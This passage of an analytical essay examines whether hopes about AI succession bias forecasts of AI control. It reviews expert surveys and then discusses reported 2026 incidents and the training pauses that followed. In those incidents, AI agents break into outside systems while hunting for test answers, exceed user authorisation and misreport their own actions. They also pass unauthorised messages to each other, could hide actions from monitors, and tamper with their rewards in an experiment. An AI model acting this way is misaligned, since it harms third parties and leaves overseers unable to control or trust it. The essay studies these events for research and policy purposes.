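The project also asked participants to say in advance what would change their minds, which makes bias easier to catch later. They suggested about 250 developments that might do so by 2030. One of the best suggestions was that METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 percentage points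 to about 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a useful question might move someone by describing a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. He would raise it to about 3.4% if an event with a one-in-five chance occurred, and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Saying so in advance commits him to those changes. If the event happens and he stays at 1%, he may have found a real flaw in the test. But if he would never have looked for that flaw after a reassuring result, we have better grounds to suspect motivated reasoning than any single forecast could give.

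The project can't show how often wishes and forecasts go together, because it had only 22 participants, chosen for their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for a date for displacement, not their opinion of it. They acknowledge that some participants might not have minded the outcome, but their main findings aren't broken down by whether participants would have welcomed it. The work later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

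### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to measuring both what people want from AI and whether they think it can be controlled. Field asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". He also asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Agreement averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

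Field found that such answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain power, and tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

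A survey taken only once can't show which of three explanations accounts for the difference between 3.4 and 1.8. People who were keen on AGI may have talked themselves into trusting the off switch, which would be desirability bias. They may instead have reasoned well, since a working off switch is a strong reason to be less afraid of building AGI. Or seeing AI as a tool may have led people both to want it and to trust the switch.

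Field favours an explanation based on knowledge. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that sceptics are often unfamiliar with AI safety research rather than fundamentally opposed to its premises. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Participants also read a randomly chosen article, usually a warning about advanced technology and otherwise an ordinary news story about AI, and their views barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect of years of study, but the result doesn't support Field's explanation. He suggests that participants may have been defensive, but they would have responded in much the same way if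 they simply had firm prior beliefs.

His closest question to succession was whether some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about. Fifty-seven percent agreed, and the answers had very little connection with the other beliefs in the survey. If sympathy for AI minds strongly affected forecasts of control, we would expect some connection. This is only slight evidence against such an effect, because people can care about an AI's welfare without wanting it in charge. Opposite tendencies might also have cancelled out, as with the shared causes described earlier.

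The AI safety researchers agreed with this statement most strongly, averaging 4.29 against 3.29 among academics, and they were also the least inclined to trust the off switch. That would be an exception to the idea that people sympathetic to AIs see no danger in them, but the group was probably very small. Each of its nine averages matches a multiple of one seventh to the two decimal places given, which suggests that it had only seven people. About 90% of the experts Field invited didn't reply, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

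Wanting AGI soon is also different from wanting AI to replace humans. The founders of Mechanize and an ordinary software company might both answer "as fast as possible", but the software company would do so because it expects to sell useful tools to people who remain in charge. Field's survey links a wish about AI to a forecast of control, but his reported results don't include a question on whether AI should replace humans.

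People's jobs are another rough indicator of what they wish for. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared economic forecasts by employees of AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. AI company staff have the most to gain from a boom, yet the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. This counts against a large effect of self-interest on the typical economic forecast. It is less informative about forecasts of whether AI can be controlled, because those can't rely on decades of growth statistics.

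### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would measure people's attitudes before showing them any evidence. Researchers would ask participants whether AI succession would be good in itself, which kinds of successor they would accept, and whether they think intelligence brings good values. They would then ask how likely control is to succeed. To find out what participants think a test result means, researchers would ask, before anyone had seen the result, how likely it would be if control were going to succeed and how likely it would be if control were going to fail.

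Researchers can't randomly assign people lifelong values, but they can try to shift those values slightly. As Liu and Ditto did with capital punishment, they could give half the participants an essay arguing that AI successors would have wonderful lives, without mentioning whether people could control them, and give the rest something unrelated to read. If the essay changed forecasts of control, prior beliefs couldn't explain the difference, because random assignment makes them about equal in both groups. Participants would then read about a real test of an AI system, with either a reassuring or an alarming result chosen at random for each person. The researchers would tell everyone about both results at the end.

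Each explanation predicts something different:

| | After the essay welcoming AI successors | After the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes shape forecasts | Forecasts of control shift towards what readers now want | People discount unwelcome results more than their earlier answers allow |
| Forecasts shape wishes | Forecasts stay the same | Bad news about control makes succession seem better in itself |
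| People have different priors | Forecasts stay the same | People update as they said they would and stay apart |
| A shared belief drives both | Forecasts change only if the essay changes that belief | Evidence that cleverer AIs behave better changes both views |

The essay might affect forecasts without motivated reasoning, because a reader who finds it persuasive may expect others to be persuaded too and therefore to stop trying to control AI. The study should ask separately whether engineers could keep an AI under control if they tried and whether they will keep trying.

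Participants also need a reason to report what they really believe. In the 1950s the psychologist Julian Rotter objected to the early card experiments on the grounds that people might have been announcing their hopes, having no need to separate them from their expectations. Later experiments that rewarded accuracy still found an effect on outright predictions. For probabilities, researchers can use a scoring rule such as the Brier score:

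score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores earn more money. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.25 if she says 10% because she hopes it won't happen. She therefore expects to earn less if she exaggerates in either direction.

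The study can score forecasts and pay people for accuracy only if the outcomes will be known soon. It could ask whether a named model will obey a shutdown order in at least 95 of 100 trials next spring, but it couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. It should therefore also ask about distant events, without scoring the answers. If wishes affected only the unscored answers, that would support Krizan and Windschitl's suggestion that people are more careful when someone will check. It would also be a reason to trust forecasts of superintelligence less, since they can't be scored soon either.

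Such a study would need many more people than the earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the average Krizan and Windschitl found for less predictable events, it would need about 390 participants who read the essay and 390 who didn't. A sample the size of Field's, split in half, could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. Too few AI experts may be willing to take part, so most participants might have to be members of the public, whose views on succession are probably less settled.

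Following the same people for several years would help researchers study wishes that an essay can't create. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel built to question experts repeatedly. They found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Differences in what experts want could explain only the disagreement, and a wish they all shared wouldn't contribute to it. A few questions about succession could be added to a panel like this at little expense.

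If a woman first approved of succession and only later decided that control was hopeless, a wish might have shaped her forecast. The opposite order would suggest that she had come to accept what she expected. She might also have picked up both views from colleagues after taking a job at an AI company, so the panel should record job changes and ask for her reasons for each view. *Why They Disagree* breaks down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. If her reasons for expecting control to fail changed every year while her forecast stayed the same, the forecast probably didn't depend on them.

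## The AI incidents and training pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are an early test of some narrow forecasts about AI, though nobody can yet score most forecasts about superintelligence. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into computers that their developers had not meant them to touch. This is evidence about whether present systems can be controlled. OpenAI and Anthropic then suspended some of their own training, which is evidence about whether AI development can be stopped.

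### July to December

- In the second week of July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, as it recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions by Meta in August and Google in September.
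- On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.
- On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
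- On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Donald Trump dismissed the concerns that weekend. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported.
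- On 20 September an OpenAI research model reached the internet during training, although the company had set it up to work offline. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done.
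- On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January.

### What the incidents show about control

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no human had told them to, so OpenAI had failed to make them do what it intended. The breach is weaker evidence about how a released chatbot behaves, because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they were capable of.

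OpenAI corrected the agents, but slowly. The agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp its importance. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

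OpenAI did better in September. Its monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This is progress, but outsiders have reason to be cautious. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

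Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, took a milder view. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Yudkowsky could accept this description, since his argument doesn't require an AI to be malicious. The agents' goal was to pass a test. Most already had the right answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found the answer.

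The breach is much less like the hidden plan that pessimists fear most. An agent can cheat on a test without having any aim that lasts beyond it. The breach also did not show that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had said might change their minds. OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

An experiment at Anthropic helps to explain such behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

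Belrose and Pope could take this as support, because developers can change what caused the bad behaviour. But developers have to find the faulty environments first. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Belrose and Pope had counted on repeated testing to reveal such problems, so this failure damages their case more than the break-ins do.

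However, their 1% figure was for a catastrophic takeover, and nothing close to one occurred. The incidents should raise that estimate somewhat, but they don't refute it. They also don't show that attempts to control a superintelligence would fail, since developers could still learn from these mistakes.

### What the pauses show about stopping AI

In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the end of August it had paused some training anyway. Senator Blumenthal had said in the Senate hearings that a pause wasn't going to happen. That forecast now looks too simple, although he was discussing a much broader pause.

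The pauses bear differently on different claims about stoppability:

| Claim | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| No leading company will slow down by choice | False. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, for weeks at a time |
| The leading companies will not slow down together | Not settled. Their heads endorsed a slower pace on the same day, but endorsing one is easier than keeping to it |
| No government will make companies slow down | Not refuted. The companies chose these pauses themselves |
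| Delay cannot prevent superintelligence | Hardly affected. Every pause was short and partial |

Most of the pauses came after a company had found serious faults in its own safeguards. They don't show that a company would pause to let the rest of the industry catch up on safety. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects at the company still continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

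Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair for a company in a race, but six weeks is tiny for someone who wants time to make superintelligence safe, at about 2% of the five-year delay in the earlier example. The founders of Mechanize already concede that people can delay a technology, so they need not revise their view.

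Rivals can also keep developing AI when some companies slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained some of them before its AI chief endorsed a slower pace, so the releases don't prove that he broke his word. But they show how little the public would notice if only some companies slowed down. In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's laboratory would carry on. He named the wrong company for the autumn of 2026, but his underlying worry still looks reasonable.

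*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter signed by 1,171 AI company employees, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. A company doesn't need them to pause by itself, so the pauses don't show that the employees were wrong. China's cooperation is especially uncertain. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

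Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the proposal with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for new DNA techniques. It argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. OpenAI and Anthropic are a partial exception, since each accepted delays while they competed for customers and investors, though neither gave up much for long.

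### Who changed their minds

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had changed his recommendation. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and the Hugging Face breach had shown him what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

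His view of what should happen therefore changed with his forecast. This is not is–ought slippage, because he stated the premise that connects the two, which is that gaining time is worthwhile when researchers can use it to reduce the risk. His claim about 2023 is open to dispute, since governments could also have used the time to write laws.

His view of stopping AI altogether changed much less. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable", but rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. All three are reasons not to want a halt, but only the first also bears on whether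 a halt is feasible, and only if authoritarian states would refuse to join it.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he thinks his own company could stop, and the part he considers infeasible must be getting everyone else to stop. But a forecast that companies won't stop can be self-fulfilling, especially when the head of one of them makes it.

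Critics have suggested financial motives for Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public on 19 November, and an analyst said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that investors were being asked to pay for its reputation for safety. That could explain the timing of his essay, but it explains less well why Anthropic delayed its next model after the sale, when investors would presumably have wanted it sooner.

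Elon Musk, who argued with Page about AI in 2015, supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public. He did not conclude from this that companies should carry on as before. However, keeping a model from the public would not have prevented the July breach, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally.

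The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic than Amodei about present plans for superintelligence, but he doesn't treat the incidents as proof that nobody can control today's AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He objects to the belief that careful management will also be enough for much more powerful AI, and considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei could agree with him about what happened in 2026 and still disagree about those future systems.

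Trump told reporters that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and added that "whoever wins with AI wins". The first remark is a forecast and the second is a reason to want rapid progress. Someone who wants to beat China has a motive to think the dangers are small, but that doesn't show that this motive produced Trump's forecast. He could also believe the dangers are real and still think losing to China would be worse.

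Zuckerberg concedes more. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, so he evidently accepts that a company can slow down when it sees a reason to. He doubts that the whole industry needs to do so together. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei discusses how to control AI but not the officials who would have the power to switch it off. A person could share that concern whether or not they expected AI to be easy to control.

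### Biased assimilation

People may have interpreted the events of 2026 to suit their existing views. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and find fault with evidence against it.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the two studies' results for some students, so that neither method always favoured the same side.

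Students who supported capital punishment and students who opposed it read the same mixed evidence. Both groups thought the study supporting their view was better conducted and more convincing. At the end, both groups said their original views had become stronger.

Lord and colleagues thought it was sometimes reasonable to be more critical of surprising evidence. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the experiment. In their view, the students' mistake was to hold an opinion more strongly because of a study they had trusted for fitting that opinion.

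Later research has cast doubt on this last result, which relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that people may say they have become more extreme even when their ratings before and after reading the evidence show no such shift. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments, including one based on the capital punishment study, and found that people on both sides moved slightly, on average, in the direction of the evidence they received. The finding that people prefer studies that support their views is more secure, but the work of Tappin and colleagues suggests that prior beliefs can produce that preference without any wish to reach a particular conclusion.

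Anthropic faced the same difficulty in explaining its own models' behaviour. The company had told Claude that its test environment was a simulation. When Claude later saw signs that it was on the real internet, it may have interpreted them to fit what it already believed, which Anthropic calls "motivated reasoning". But Claude had also been told explicitly that it had no internet access, and someone who trusts such an assurance should need strong evidence to abandon it. Anthropic accepts that the set-up contributed and is still investigating.

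For human forecasters, the direction of change is more revealing than the size of the remaining disagreement. Suppose that the July breach was three times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is easy. Someone who put the chance that control will fail at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone at 95% should move to about 98%. They would still disagree almost completely, and the gap would have grown slightly, but both would have become more pessimistic. Under the pattern that Lord and colleagues reported, the optimist would instead become more confident that control is easy.

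Amodei wants AI to succeed and runs a company that sells it, yet he treated a rival's accident as a warning about his own company. OpenAI had even more reason to play down the breach, but called it a "warning shot". Mowshowitz also conceded a point that doesn't help his side. These reactions look more like ordinary updating from different starting beliefs than like biased assimilation.

Trump's remark fits biased assimilation better, since he dismissed the danger two months after a serious incident. But he may have known little about the breach, or already thought the danger so small that one harmless-looking case barely changed his estimate. His one-sentence answer to a reporter isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

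The reactions also come from people who chose to speak in public, often on behalf of a company or a government. Their private estimates may have changed more or less than their public statements did. Their reactions would be easier to judge if they had written down beforehand what they expected AI agents to do in 2026. Anthropic will soon have a chance to do something similar. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic publishes its standard for that decision before it has the results, outsiders will be able to tell whether it acted on the results or changed the standard to suit its plans.
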